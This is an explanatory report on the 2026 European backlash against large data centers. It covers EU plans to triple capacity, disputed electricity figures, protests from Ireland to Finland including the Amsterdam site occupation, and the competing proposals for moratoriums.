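# The backlash against data centers in Europe

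## Data centers in Europe and the plan to triple them

A data center is a building that houses servers, the computers that store data and run programs for people elsewhere, along with their power supply and cooling. Email, card payments, streamed films and AI chatbots all depend on them. In 2026, opposition to large data centers in Europe grew from local planning disputes into a continent-wide campaign for a moratorium, a temporary halt to new projects. At the same time, the European Union was trying to triple its data center capacity, largely for AI. Much of the dispute is about quantities, especially of electricity, and published figures often differ because they measure different things.

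### Four kinds of data center

*Data centres*, a briefing for the British parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), sorts data centers by use and ownership. An enterprise data center belongs to a single organization, such as a bank, that runs it for its own use. In a colocation data center, the operator rents space and power to other companies. A hyperscale data center is a very large site built by or for one big cloud company, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which rents computing to customers over the internet. An AI data center has the specialized equipment needed to develop AI.

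In practice, these kinds of data center overlap. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the EU executive's study of its own proposed law on data centers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google often lease new colocation space, and the three will probably drive 65% of European demand for data centers by 2028. So a building that a town council approves as colocation may have a single American tenant. A hyperscale site may also be full of AI equipment.

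AI data centers draw more power than other data centers because of their chips. Ordinary servers run on general-purpose processors and are idle for much of the day. AI runs on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of similar calculations in parallel. Each accelerator uses far more electricity than an ordinary processor, and operators pack them close together, which makes them harder to cool. Training a model, when it learns from data, can keep thousands of accelerators busy for weeks. Running the finished model, called inference, takes much less computing per request, but requests arrive continuously.

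According to the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), the best-equipped of the EU's publicly funded AI supercomputers had up to 25,000 advanced AI processors. The "gigafactories" that the Commission hopes to see would each have more than 100,000. If each processor draws about a kilowatt, which is roughly right for a recent high-end chip, 100,000 of them would need about 100 megawatts, not including cooling.

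### Capacity, consumption and efficiency

Capacity is the most power that a data center can draw, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Consumption is the electricity that the site uses over a year, measured in gigawatt-hours (GWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand gigawatt-hours). The load factor is consumption as a share of what the site would use if it ran at full capacity all year.

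Take a site with a capacity of 100 MW and a load factor of 65%. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

100 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.65 = 569,400 MWh, or about 569 GWh

At full capacity the same site would use 876 GWh. Real sites use less because a new building can take several years to fill with servers, and the servers typically do not reach their rated maximum, according to *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025), a commentary from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris.

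Some of the 569 GWh goes to cooling and other overheads instead of computing. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity divided by what its computers use, so 1.0 would be perfect. If the example site has a PUE of 1.2, its computers use about 475 GWh and the overheads use the other 95 GWh or so. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the liters of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing. For the same computing, the example site would need about 47,000 cubic meters of water a year at a WUE of 0.1 and about 475,000 at a WUE of 1.0.

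Those two water figures are not arbitrary. The Commission proposed an EU rating scheme in September 2026 that would grade each large data center from A to G, and The National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) sets out the thresholds. A site gets an A for water at a WUE of 0.1 or less and a G above 1.0. For energy, the A requires a PUE of 1.15 or less and the G applies above 1.9. The example site, at 1.2, would just miss the top grade. (PUE has a well-known blind spot, though. Electricity that goes into idle servers counts as computing, so a hall of machines doing nothing useful can still score very well.)

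"Capacity" can also refer to either the servers alone, which the industry calls IT load, or the whole site, and announcements of new projects often don't specify which. If the 100 MW in the example were IT load, then at a PUE of 1.2 the whole site could draw 120 MW, and its yearly consumption would be 683 GWh instead of 569.

### How large the European sector is

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimates that EU data centers have around 9 GW of IT load. The European Commission puts their 2025 capacity at 12.4 GW.

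The Commission's figure of 12.4 GW apparently covers only IT load, as its 2036 projection explicitly does. That projection is 42 GW after growth of 12% a year, which implies a starting point of about 12 GW eleven years earlier. The gap between the Commission's figure and BloombergNEF's 9 GW is therefore probably not due to the Commission counting whole sites and BloombergNEF counting only servers, even though overheads of about a third would turn 9 GW into 12.

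The two totals more likely differ because they count different buildings. The Commission's number comes from *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026), which the consultancy Technopolis and its partners researched and the Commission released in August. The researchers started with the commercial sites in an online directory called Data Center Map, then added sites from their own survey and any publicly known hyperscale sites. They left out private enterprise data centers. A count like this depends on how complete the directory is and on whether a half-empty building is counted at its full design capacity, so two careful teams could easily end up a few gigawatts apart. Many figures for "Europe" include the United Kingdom, which has about 2 GW according to Clark and colleagues, but neither of these totals does.

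The Commission usually puts data centers' electricity consumption at 68 TWh in 2024 and 114 TWh by 2030. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* attributes both figures to the IEA, while Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres*, on a draft of the rating rules, credits both the IEA and the European electricity lobby. The European Commission's *In focus* (2025) gives 70 and 115 TWh, which looks like rounding. More importantly, these figures are estimates. In the same article, the Commission conceded that precise consumption data were lacking, even though an EU scheme introduced in 2024 required larger sites to report on their energy performance.

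The 68 TWh is around 2.5% of the EU's electricity, according to the European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026). The share varies widely by country, and in Ireland it was 22% in 2025.

Comparing the capacity and consumption figures gives a rough check on both. If 12.4 GW is the maximum power draw of whole sites, running at full power would take about 109 TWh a year, so 68 TWh implies a load factor of 63%. If it covers only IT equipment, the sites' maximum draw is higher and the load factor falls to about half. The figures do not quite match in year or coverage, so the comparison is inconclusive, but on either reading the European sector as a whole runs well below its nominal capacity.

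### Where the data centers are

Europe's established data center clusters are in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, which the industry calls FLAP-D. Germany, the Netherlands, France and Ireland together hold 65% of EU capacity, according to the European Commission. Operators chose the five cities for their network connections and business customers. Dublin also offered low corporate tax and undersea cables to the United States.

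Signals take longer to travel over longer distances. A round trip between Poland and Frankfurt takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, compared with less than 5 between Frankfurt and Amsterdam. A chatbot user would not notice the difference, but the Commission gives the example of a financial technology company in Warsaw that could be at a disadvantage because of the longer delay. Such delays hardly affect AI training, so developers can put training sites wherever power and land are available.

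Newer regions are attracting data centers. Lombardy (the region around Milan) and Copenhagen have become significant markets, and developers have announced large projects in Finland and in Spain, where Aragon in the northeast is the main destination. A data center takes a year or two to build, but in the old clusters a grid connection, the right to draw a given amount of power from the network, can take far longer. The IEA finds that these delays are sending investors elsewhere, though most announced capacity is still planned for the existing hubs. Projects are also getting bigger. In the Netherlands, the average planned data center has more than three times the capacity of the average operating one, and in Spain, seven times.

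### Europe and the United States

Europe's share of the world's data center capacity fell from more than 25% in 2015 to 15% in 2024, according to IEA figures, because the American and Chinese markets grew faster.

Estimates differ on how far the EU now trails the United States in data center capacity. BloombergNEF puts EU capacity at less than a quarter of the American total. The European Commission puts the EU at 20% of the world total in 2025 and the United States at 42%, which would make the EU nearly half as large. These ratios are too far apart to reconcile, and the Commission's looks high because it gives the EU alone a larger share of the world total than the IEA gave all of Europe a year earlier.

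Whether tripling would take the EU past current American capacity depends on the estimate used. The Commission's shares imply that the United States has about 26 GW, and tripling would give the EU 37 GW. On BloombergNEF's numbers, the United States already has more than 36 GW, and tripling would give the EU only 27 GW. American companies are still building, so the goal cannot realistically be read as parity with the United States.

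### The target and its date

In its AI action plan of 9 April 2025, the European Commission set a target of at least tripling the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, which means between 2030 and 2032, counting from the announcement. It also aimed to have enough capacity by 2035 to meet the needs of European businesses and public administrations.

The deadline is now unclear. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a law proposed on 3 June 2026 to speed up construction and reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers, repeats the phrase "next five-to-seven years" fourteen months later. Taken literally, this moves the date to between 2031 and 2033. But in the accompanying impact assessment, the EU at least triples its capacity "by 2030".

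Even official forecasts suggest that capacity will not triple by 2030. The European Commission's energy roadmap, published on the same day as the proposed law, projects growth from about 12 GW in 2025 to around 28 GW in 2030, or 2.3 times as much. The IEA expects growth of only 70% in Europe between 2024 and 2030, partly because of congested grids. Projects announced by developers add up to around 130% of existing capacity, according to the IEA. Building all of them would therefore also give Europe about 2.3 times its existing capacity, and the IEA does not expect all of them to go ahead.

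The EU may well triple its data center capacity eventually even without a new law. The European Commission's projection of 42 GW in 2036 assumes that current policies continue, and at 12% growth a year, capacity would pass 37 GW in about 2035. If the projection is right, the new law would mainly bring the tripling forward by three to five years and influence where data centers are built and on what terms.

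The figure of 114 TWh is too low for a tripled sector. Going from 68 to 114 TWh is an increase of 68%, which fits the IEA's modest forecast for capacity rather than the Commission's target. Three times today's capacity at today's load factor would use around 200 TWh a year. More efficient cooling would lower that somewhat, while AI sites that run closer to their limits would raise it.

Stop Dirty Data Centres, a coalition of more than 100 campaign groups, wants construction to pause until there is a democratic way to decide which projects Europe needs. It believes that data centers strain power grids, water supplies and household budgets while serving American companies. The operators, whose trade association EUDCA supports the tripling, say that data centers in Europe strengthen its digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to run its digital services under its own law and control. They also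 say that the industry's investment in clean power makes Europe less reliant on imported fuel. The European Commission wants data centers built quickly under new rules, with faster permits for developers and public ratings of each large site's energy and water use.

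## How local disputes became a European campaign

Europeans were fighting data centers long before 2026, but mostly one project at a time. During 2026 the disputes spread to more countries and the groups involved began to coordinate. By November more than 100 groups were protesting under one name.

### The earlier fights

The main demand of the 2026 campaign had already been made in Ireland. In 2021, the left-wing party People Before Profit held street protests for a ban on new data centers, including one in Cork (Echo Live, *Protest against new data centre developments held in Cork*). The party put data centers' share of Irish electricity use at 11%, about half what it is now. Another group, Not Here Not Anywhere, campaigned for a pause and partly succeeded when the national regulator announced a limit on data centers around Dublin (openDemocracy, *Crece el activismo climático contra los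 centros de datos*). In July 2024, Friends of the Earth demanded an immediate moratorium on new data center connections (The Irish Times, *Friends of the Earth calls for temporary ban on new data centres*, 2024).

Elsewhere, the early fights were about particular companies' plans. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, residents opposed a hyperscale data center that Meta wanted to build on farmland, and Meta dropped the plan in 2022. In Aragon, campaigners objected to the water and electricity that Amazon's growing sites would need. Activists from Ireland, the Netherlands and Chile compared their experiences at talks hosted by the University of Cambridge, but there was no common European campaign.

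Opposition grew faster in 2026, as it did in Kronstorf, an Austrian municipality of 3,500 people where Google is building a hyperscale data center on 50 hectares. Austria already had about 50 data centers, but almost nobody cared about them until that spring, according to Wiener Zeitung's *Google Kronstorf*. In mid-April, a podcast discussed the project's possible environmental effects. The first rally, in June, drew about a dozen people and little attention. A month later, about 200 people came, along with much of the national press. By early September, about 58,000 people had signed a petition.

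Some opponents were also prepared to break the law. In June, dozens of activists occupied a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam that a much larger crowd would enter in November, according to Metro's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026). On 30 August, activists climbed onto the roof of Google's unfinished building in Kronstorf. They wanted work to stop there and at every other planned data center in Austria, according to 5min.at's *Google-Baustelle in Kronstorf besetzt*. The action was small, with about 15 people on the roof, according to News.at's *Protestaktion gegen Google-Rechenzentrum in Oberösterreich* (2026).

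### September 2026

On 26 September the German broadcaster DW reported in *Backlash over data centers tests Europe's AI ambitions* (2026) that data centers were triggering protests across Europe. The European Commission had announced its efficiency ratings the same week. Europe had just had its hottest summer on record, during which some areas restricted water use for residents, farmers and even nuclear power plants. DW linked the heat to worries about the water that data centers would need in future summers. In Austria, at least, marchers voiced such worries that month, chanting that their water was being stolen.

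DW gave three examples of the backlash, and a Spanish version of the article, Formosa Deportiva's *La reacción contra los centros de datos pone a prueba las ambiciones*, includes the same three. Only one was a street protest, and two need some correction.

The street protest was in Linz, about half an hour's drive north of Kronstorf. aufstehn.at, the platform that hosted the petition, gives the date as 11 September in its notice *Demo gegen KI-Rechenzentrum in Kronstorf* (2026). Organizers counted about 400 people. DW placed the protest outside Google's offices, but Wiener Zeitung described a march from the provincial government's building, across the main square, to a museum on the other side of the Danube.

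DW's second example was Killala, a village in the west of Ireland, where a data center's planning permission was overturned. DW credited the novelist Sally Rooney with leading the successful campaign. Rooney did object to the project, but another objector lodged the successful appeal, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026).

The third example was Étrechet, a village in central France where Google wants to build a site that could draw around 1 GW. Mayor Florence Laurent and four councillors resigned in protest. Laurent said she felt powerless because the village had no say in the decision.

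DW left out at least two other events in September. In Ireland, residents of Naas, a town southwest of Dublin, protested outside the county council's offices over land zoned for a data center, according to The Irish Times' *‘They’re getting electricity for way lower prices’* (2026). In Finland, a citizens' initiative for stricter regulation of data centers collected 50,000 signatures in three days, enough to require parliament to consider it. That figure comes from *European opposition mounts to AI data centre boom*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times.

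These events do not appear to have been coordinated. They had different organizers and targets, and some were not protests. The trend DW described predates September and seems to have been building since at least June, when rallies against the Kronstorf project in Austria began. Those rallies grew in July. ERR's *Ka Euroopas kasvab vastuseis suurte andmekeskuste rajamisele*, which summarizes reporting by Politico, also mentions protests in France and Italy.

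### Milan and Helsinki in October

On 10 October, more than 1,000 people gathered in Milan's Piazza della Scala for what organizers called Italy's first national demonstration against data centers. They wanted a moratorium on new projects and a national strategy for the industry. According to *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, the crowd included representatives of around 40 local committees, and the demonstration followed a series of growing protests in towns around Milan.

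The number of committees, 40, is arguably more significant than the turnout of a thousand people, which was small for a city of Milan's size and works out at about 25 per committee. With 40 local groups in Italy, most of them apparently in or near Lombardy, many towns had organized opposition before any European campaign called on them.

Finland's protests began over forest clearing. A Google subsidiary had felled about 330 hectares in Muhos and almost 200 in Kajaani for data centers before the environmental impact assessments were complete, according to Dagens PS's *Revolten mot datacenter når Norden*. Authorities stopped the work, and the head of Google in Finland apologized. On 12 October, protesters gathered outside Google's Helsinki office. Police estimated the crowd at 50 to 100 and organizers at about 150, according to Helsinki Times' *Protesters gathered outside Google's Helsinki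 office over data centre projects*.

Some of the people outside the office opposed data centers altogether, while others cared mainly about the forest and the weak penalties for clearing it. Fewer than ten members of a far-right movement also turned up across the street, and the main crowd shouted at them to leave.

### Stop Dirty Data Centres

Stop Dirty Data Centres, the campaign that brought these groups together, is a coalition coordinated by Owen Espley. Its supporters include Greenpeace UK, several Friends of the Earth groups and Extinction Rebellion Bristol, according to TechRadar's *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition*. Digital rights groups also belong to it, including Foxglove, a London organization that campaigns for a fairer tech industry.

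The members want local, national or European moratoriums that would apply only to large new data centers. The campaign does not ask for existing data centers to close. Some of its organizers see no need to build any more data centers of any size.

The coalition called two days of action for 6 and 7 November, the same week as the US midterm elections. Opponents of data centers did well in those elections, and Espley said the results reflected concerns shared by communities on both sides of the Atlantic.

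Published counts of the campaign's size differ. AP and most other outlets reported 15 countries, usually with more than 100 groups. The Irish Times' *‘All the benefit is for Big Tech’* (2026) reported almost 100 protests in 16 countries. The Journal's *Thousands gather in Dublin for Ireland’s first national protest against data centres* reported 85 groups in 10 countries. The most likely explanation is that groups kept signing up and some outlets used an older list. Another possibility is that some planned events never happened.

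Some of these events were protests only in a loose sense. The program included walking tours, bike rides, public talks and poetry readings, according to Infobae's *Más de 100 grupos protestaron en 15 países de Europa* (2026). In Madrid, people walked along the Manzanares river. Organizers expected crowds ranging from a handful of people at the smaller events to a few hundred at the largest, according to Antena 3's *Proteste în 15 țări din Europa, vineri și sâmbătă*, which cited a Guardian article.

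### The occupation in Amsterdam

On 6 November activists broke into a construction site in Amsterdam's Sloterdijk district, where Pure Data Centres is building a data center for Microsoft. The break-in got more attention than any other event, although the campaign had not organized it.

Pure Data Centres owns the site, and the investment firm Oaktree backs it, according to Head Topics' *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam*. The project would have three towers about 85 meters high and cost more than $1 billion. It received its permit before Dutch limits on very large data centers took effect, and splitting it into three buildings also allowed it to avoid local rules, according to Lupa.cz's *Protesty proti datacentrům dorazily do Evropy, v Amsterdamu demonstranti pronikli na staveniště*.

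Protesters said that the site would use as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households. Africanews' *Netherlands* (2026) pointed out that nobody has independently established this. Amsterdam has almost half a million households. If each uses about 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, together they use about 1 TWh, and the data center would have to draw roughly 114 MW around the clock to match them. That would be a lot for a project of this price, though not absurd.

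Two groups had called people to the site that day. Fossielvrij NL, a climate organization, planned an ordinary demonstration next to it, while Geef Tegengas ("Push Back" in AP's translation) planned to occupy it. Geef Tegengas blockades ports, infrastructure and building sites to campaign against fossil fuels, capitalism, military expansion and big tech, according to European Pravda's *У Нідерландах поліція затримала до 200 осіб під час акції протесту* (2026), which drew on the German agency dpa.

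According to the police account in Nieuws.nl's *Politie houdt 150 tot 200 demonstranten aan bij datacentrum*, officers stopped people on the way to the site for carrying an angle grinder and climbing gear, and repeated requests to hand these over led to confrontations. The activists then got in by climbing the fence with ladders and cutting a hole in it for others. Some went up the scaffolding and a crane, where they hung a banner against data centers and AI, and others spray-painted slogans on the concrete foundations. A reporter for the Dutch agency ANP saw riot police use batons and pepper spray to keep about 30 people outside the fence. Construction stopped for the day.

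The mayor eventually ordered the demonstration to end. Some of the occupiers left by themselves, and riot police removed the rest.

Reports disagree on how many people got into the Microsoft construction site. ANP's reporter wrote of dozens and Africanews of about 100, while Origo's *Több százan törtek be a Microsoft építkezésére* (2026) cites the organizers' claim of about 500. Police arrested an estimated 150 to 200 people on suspicion of trespassing, and some occupiers had already left, so the crowd inside was probably larger than the first reports suggested, though the organizers' figure may still be too high.

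LB.ua's *У Європі відбулися протести проти будівництва дата-центрів для штучного інтелекту* (2026), citing Bloomberg, mentions only one arrest. That is almost certainly an early count, because the higher figure comes from the police. Police also said some of those arrested were carrying items probably stolen from the site, and they suspected others of damaging property. The first reports mentioned no charges against specific people.

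Microsoft responded that it understood people felt strongly about the project and respected their right to say so peacefully. It added that it did not condone breaking the law or endangering people, the Los Angeles Times reported. Pure Data Centres asked the occupiers to leave safely and offered to discuss the development with them.

Much of the anger was directed at Microsoft and AI, and a more efficient building would not have resolved it. In a statement published in Blik op Nieuws' *Honderden activisten bezetten bouwplaats datacenter Amsterdam*, Geef Tegengas accused Microsoft of a role in the rise of fascism, climate destruction and genocide. Pro-Palestinian activists joined in because Microsoft provides services to the Israeli army. The statement also raised local complaints, including that the data center would use scarce grid capacity that new homes need.

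Geef Tegengas, the group behind the occupation, is not a recognized member of the Stop Dirty Data Centres campaign, according to reporting by the trade publication DCD cited by Infobae, though many news reports treated the occupation as the opening of the campaign's weekend. The campaign's event in Amsterdam was a seminar near the site. The occupation and the campaign were not clearly separate, however. Fossielvrij NL, Extinction Rebellion and the digital rights group Leitmotiv supported the occupiers, and about 100 people from these and other groups stood outside the fence and listened to speeches about data centers and democracy.

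### The marches in Dublin, Helsinki and elsewhere

The largest event was in Dublin on 7 November, when Friends of the Earth Ireland held the country's first national protest against data centers. About 2,000 people came, according to 444's *Írországban és Finnországban is tüntettek az adatközpontok elszaporodása ellen* (2026), which credits the Irish and Finnish national broadcasters, RTÉ and Yle. Bloomberg gave the same number. The Journal reported "thousands", while The Irish Times' *‘They are tearing communities apart’* (2026) reported "hundreds". The best available figure is 2,000, several times what the organizers had expected.

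The Dublin march had more political support than any of the others. Politicians from Sinn Féin, the Social Democrats, the Greens and People Before Profit took part, as did local groups from at least seven counties. Some of these groups had been fighting their own planning cases for months or years without much contact with one another. One group came by bus from Kilmeaden, a village in County Waterford, two weeks after planners refused a data center on the site of the village's old cheese factory. Amanda Power, a member of the group, recalled that when the developer first applied, some of her neighbors did not know what a data center was.

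In Helsinki, the march went past Google's office. Bloomberg put the turnout at about 1,300 and Yle at up to 1,500, according to Omni's *Protester mot datacenter i Danmark och Finland*. That was roughly ten times the crowd that had gathered outside Google's office less than four weeks earlier. People also marched in other Finnish towns, and organizers later put the national total at about 3,000.

Protests in other capitals were far smaller. About 100 people protested outside the Polish parliament in Warsaw on the Friday, on behalf of communities near the city where companies plan to build data centers. A dozen people gathered at a data center on the edge of Berlin. The next day, more than 130 people attended a conference in Berlin for opponents of data centers, where groups that use blockades and sabotage shared experience with groups that work through council meetings. Campaigners in Edinburgh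 marched to the Scottish Parliament, but there seems to be no published count of the marchers.

Smaller protests took place in Bristol, Zagreb and Aragon's capital, Zaragoza, and outside a Microsoft data center near Køge, Denmark. In Nottinghamshire, England, a local coalition demonstrated at the county hall against two projects that it said would each draw a gigawatt of power.

The reported counts for the two days add up to around 6,000 people, more than four fifths of them in Ireland and Finland. The true total must be higher because most of the events had no count, but those events were mostly small. The campaign is therefore continental in that it has groups in many countries, but in November it was a mass movement in perhaps two of them.

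### After the days of action

By early December, nothing on the scale of the November weekend had followed, but the local disputes continued. On 28 November Google announced that it had halted construction near Charleroi, Belgium, after authorities ruled that the construction lacked proper planning permission. In Greece, opponents were challenging data centers in court. The Finnish citizens' initiative passed 100,000 signatures. In Naas, residents were fighting two developments, although Microsoft had not yet applied for permission to build the one closest to their homes.

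At the end of November, AFP judged opposition across Europe to be "still largely localised", even as it brought together campaigners from several countries. That seems right. The local groups came first, and most still focus on a particular site and council, but the coalition gave them a shared demand and a date.

### How many people agree with the protesters

In Ireland, most people side with the protesters. In an Ipsos B&A poll on 21 and 22 September 2026, 61% of respondents said the building of data centers should stop "for the time being at least", 23% disagreed and 16% had no opinion. The firm interviewed 1,200 adults face to face in their homes, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, according to *Majority of people want data-centre construction to stop* (2026) in The Irish Times, which commissioned the poll.

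The poll shows that most Irish voters would accept a moratorium, but not how long they want it to last or what should end it. People who want a permanent ban and people who want a short delay can both agree with a pause "for the time being at least".

Irish opposition has probably grown, though it is hard to tell by how much. In 2024 a Friends of the Earth campaigner cited a survey by another firm, Ireland Thinks, in which 51% supported a pause. A rise of ten points in two years would be large, but the two firms may have asked different questions in different ways. There is also anecdotal evidence of a shift from Power, a campaigner, who said that there had been a big turn in public opinion in the past year.

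Ireland is also a poor guide to the rest of Europe, because data centers use a far larger share of its electricity than of the EU's and people there have had years to form a view. Even in Ireland, a data center can matter little to people who live nearby. When The Irish Times visited Killala after the refusal, the woman who runs the village pub had not heard anyone mention it.

In a survey that the German energy company E.ON published in the spring, nearly three quarters of respondents said they would be more likely to welcome data centers near residential areas if the waste heat went into the local heating network, according to DW. This is compatible with the Irish result, because the Irish question was about whether to keep building data centers in general, while E.ON's was about whether a particular benefit would make a nearby one more attractive. The E.ON figure does not show that three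 quarters of people would accept a data center near their homes, since it would include firm opponents who softened slightly and people who never minded.

The sponsors also had different interests. E.ON, an energy company, has commercial reasons to ask about heating networks, while The Irish Times wanted to know where voters stood on a political dispute. These interests help explain why E.ON's survey asked people about a benefit and the newspaper's asked about a halt, but they are not a reason to distrust the answers.

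Petitions are weaker evidence of public opinion than polls because only supporters sign them, but they do show what opponents of data centers want. The Austrian petition, with 58,000 signatures, demands a full and transparent review of the Kronstorf project. The Finnish initiative calls for stricter regulation. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, has collected more than 160,000 signatures in Germany on a petition to regulate the data centers of companies such as Google and Amazon. Nearly 2% of Finland's population has signed, compared with about 0.6% in Austria and 0.2% in Germany. All three petitions call for closer control of data centers, a milder demand than the moratorium that the coalition marched for in November.

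## The opponents' case for a pause

*The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for a pause. Three of its four authors belong to groups that support one. Michelle Thorne works for the Green Web Foundation, which backs the Stop Dirty Data Centres campaign. Aurora Gomez Delgado co-founded the Spanish group Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("Your Cloud Dries My River"), and Rosi Leonard is with Friends of the Earth Ireland.

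### The argument

Reduced to its steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. Nobody has shown that Europe needs three times its present data center capacity.
2. Households and other industries bear much of the cost of new data centers.
3. The gains go mainly to American technology companies.
4. Companies and officials make the decisions in secret.
5. Data centers, and the gas plants that supply them, are hard to undo.
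6. Europe should therefore stop building large data centers until the European Commission has made its case.

The opponents argue that the Commission must show that more data centers are needed. They say it has set a target without explaining the number or showing how companies use existing data centers, many of which they believe are partly idle. They also see circular reasoning in the plan, because the EU wants to create demand for AI that would then justify the buildings.

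Opponents argue that computing can grow much faster than power grids and water supplies, so other users go without. They cite a large Dutch data center that got priority on the grid while builders could not go ahead with homes or with 50 schools and daycare centers. Such claims are hard to check because the EU treats figures for individual sites as confidential.

The authors say least about how permanent the effects of data centers would be. They warn that Europe will lock itself into fossil fuels and American technology, but do not estimate for how long. *Hyperscale AI data centres* (2026), a briefing from the climate coalition Stop Climate Chaos Scotland, gives permanence more emphasis. The coalition accepts that AI could benefit society but wants governments to take precautions against irreversible environmental damage.

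United Nations special rapporteur Pedro Arrojo has also urged states to promote a moratorium, according to Zientzia.eus' *Data centers*. Gomez says her group asked him to look into the subject, so his support is not entirely independent of the movement.

### What would stop, and for how long

Thorne and colleagues want to pause the construction of new large-scale data centers, but they give no size threshold and no duration. The pause would end once the Commission had demonstrated six things:

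- how much more capacity Europe needs
- who will benefit
- how projects will avoid environmental harm
- how the expansion fits with binding climate commitments
- how data centers will support new renewable power instead of competing for existing supplies
- how governments will protect households from higher costs

They do not say who would judge the answers.

The campaign also leaves open when the pause would end. Its website describes a pause until social and environmental concerns are resolved, Infobae reported. But Mesazhi's *Paralajmërohen protesta në mbarë Evropën kundër zgjerimit të qendrave të të dhënave* quotes a passage in which the pause lasts until citizens decide democratically what would make AI and data centers serve people and the planet. Either condition could be met without the other, since a government could fix the water and power problems without consulting citizens, and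 citizens could vote for data centers that leave both problems unresolved.

National groups are more specific, above all in France. In March 2025 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published *« Simplification » Bill* (2025), which called for a two-year moratorium on data centers above 2,000 square meters or 2 MW, to allow time for a public debate, perhaps through a citizens' convention. The legal text, *Amendement n° CS1239* by the Green members of parliament Davi and Belluco (2025), was stricter. It would have let permits resume only if the French population approved, after a consultation of at least two years. The amendment failed.

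Friends of the Earth Ireland (2026) wrote to the Irish energy minister on behalf of 28 organizations, including trade unionists, a bird charity and an order of nuns. The British demand for a pause comes from a petition by the environmental charity Global Action Plan, *Tell the Government to stop dirty data centres*.

| Proposal | What would stop | Size | What would end the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
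| Thorne and colleagues | Construction in Europe | "Large-scale", no figure | Answers to six questions |
| Davi and Belluco | New permits in France | From 2,000 m² or 2 MW | Public approval after at least two years of consultation |
| Friends of the Earth Ireland | New grid connections in Ireland | Any | Independent assessment, and clear removal, of the threat to energy and water systems |
| Stop Climate Chaos Scotland | New hyperscale developments in Scotland | Hyperscale, no figure | A published grid and climate analysis, a draft definition of "green data centre" and mandatory environmental assessments |
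| Global Action Plan | Construction of AI data centers in the UK | Any | A government framework on how many, what for, where and how much harm is acceptable |

"Large" data centers vary widely in size. The Scottish coalition says Scotland's 11 existing data centers together draw 10 MW, a twentieth of what the smallest hyperscale project would need. That project would therefore need about 200 MW, a hundred times the French threshold.

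La Quadrature du Net argued that its floor-area limit would not hinder public projects, but that looks wrong for AI. The best-equipped of the EU's publicly funded supercomputers has thousands of AI processors and needs several times the 2 MW power limit, so the limit would block another one like it. Any fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to split their projects to stay below it, as with the three Microsoft towers in Amsterdam.

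Some of the conditions for ending the pause may be impossible to meet. The three Scottish steps are mostly paperwork, but the coalition also opposes any hyperscale data center that is not zero carbon or that relies on fossil fuel for backup. In the same briefing, it says data centers cannot run on renewables alone. If it is right, few applicants could qualify and the pause would in practice be a ban. The Irish demand has since narrowed. In a statement on the 2027 budget, reported in the Westmeath Examiner's *Friends of the Earth Ireland calls on Government to rule out subsidies*, Friends of the Earth asked for a temporary halt to hyperscale sites only.

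Actual pauses have been more modest. Norway's grid operator has stopped taking applications from new data centers until 1 August 2027, according to BNT's *Страхове от изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian television report. The government is using the time to write a licensing scheme that favors defense, health care, emergency services, telecoms and finance, which is a much smaller task than deciding how much computing Europe needs. The Dutch government halted new permits for hyperscale sites for nine months in 2022, with exemptions for parts of two provinces, according to Tech Monitor's *Inside the data centre moratorium movement*. Singapore stopped approvals in 2019 and resumed them with conditions in 2022, according to *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend*, an article in the German outlet Netzpolitik.

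### Who wants what

People who live near a proposed site usually care most about the site itself. In Cuarte, a village in Aragon next to an Amazon construction site, residents organized a "referendum" on WhatsApp. Of the 144 people who responded, 95% were against the data centers, according to NPR's *How the movement against data centers has gone global* (2026). Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty data centres* reports that campaigners in London's Brick Lane want social housing on the brewery site where a developer plans a data center.

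Residents who want a pause can be friendly to the technology. In The Ecologist's *Hyperscale data centre protests* (2026), Leigh Tugwood of the residents' association in Iver Heath, west of London, welcomes the potential benefits of IT and rejects the label "Hi-Tech NIMBYs". Tugwood supports a moratorium on hyperscale sites until there has been a public inquiry and local people have designed a process for consulting them.

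Many environmental groups would accept data centers on strict conditions. In August 2026, the Spanish government proposed requirements for sites above 1 MW. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) said these would let Spain choose the projects with the most benefits and the least environmental impact. Five groups, including Greenpeace and WWF, called the draft decree insufficient. They wanted caps on water and energy use, fully renewable power and an assessment of all the data centers in an area together, according to Infobae's *Ecologistas tachan el proyecto de RD de centros de datos como "insuficiente"* (2026). FCQ (2026), a foundation that protects bearded vultures, also filed objections but credited the decree with advancing a shared goal of sustainable and sovereign digital infrastructure.

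Some groups that want conditions on data centers also want a pause. Greenpeace, for example, contributed to a 50-page document expressing regret that the decree left out moratoriums, according to El Periódico's *Inadmisible": Colectivos ecoligistas acusan al Gobierno de facilitar la opacidad* (2026). WeMove Europe's petition *Run EU data centres on 100% renewables!* (2026) calls for new sites to run entirely on new, local renewable power, and for none to be built until they are compatible with climate goals.

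Digital rights groups care more about who controls the computing. La Quadrature du Net wants the public debate to cover what people use digital services for and how to end dependence on the big multinationals. AlgorithmWatch's *How to Resist Data Centers*, a guide for local groups, recommends smaller, decentralized facilities that serve local needs. It also warns that looking "anti-tech" can hurt a campaign.

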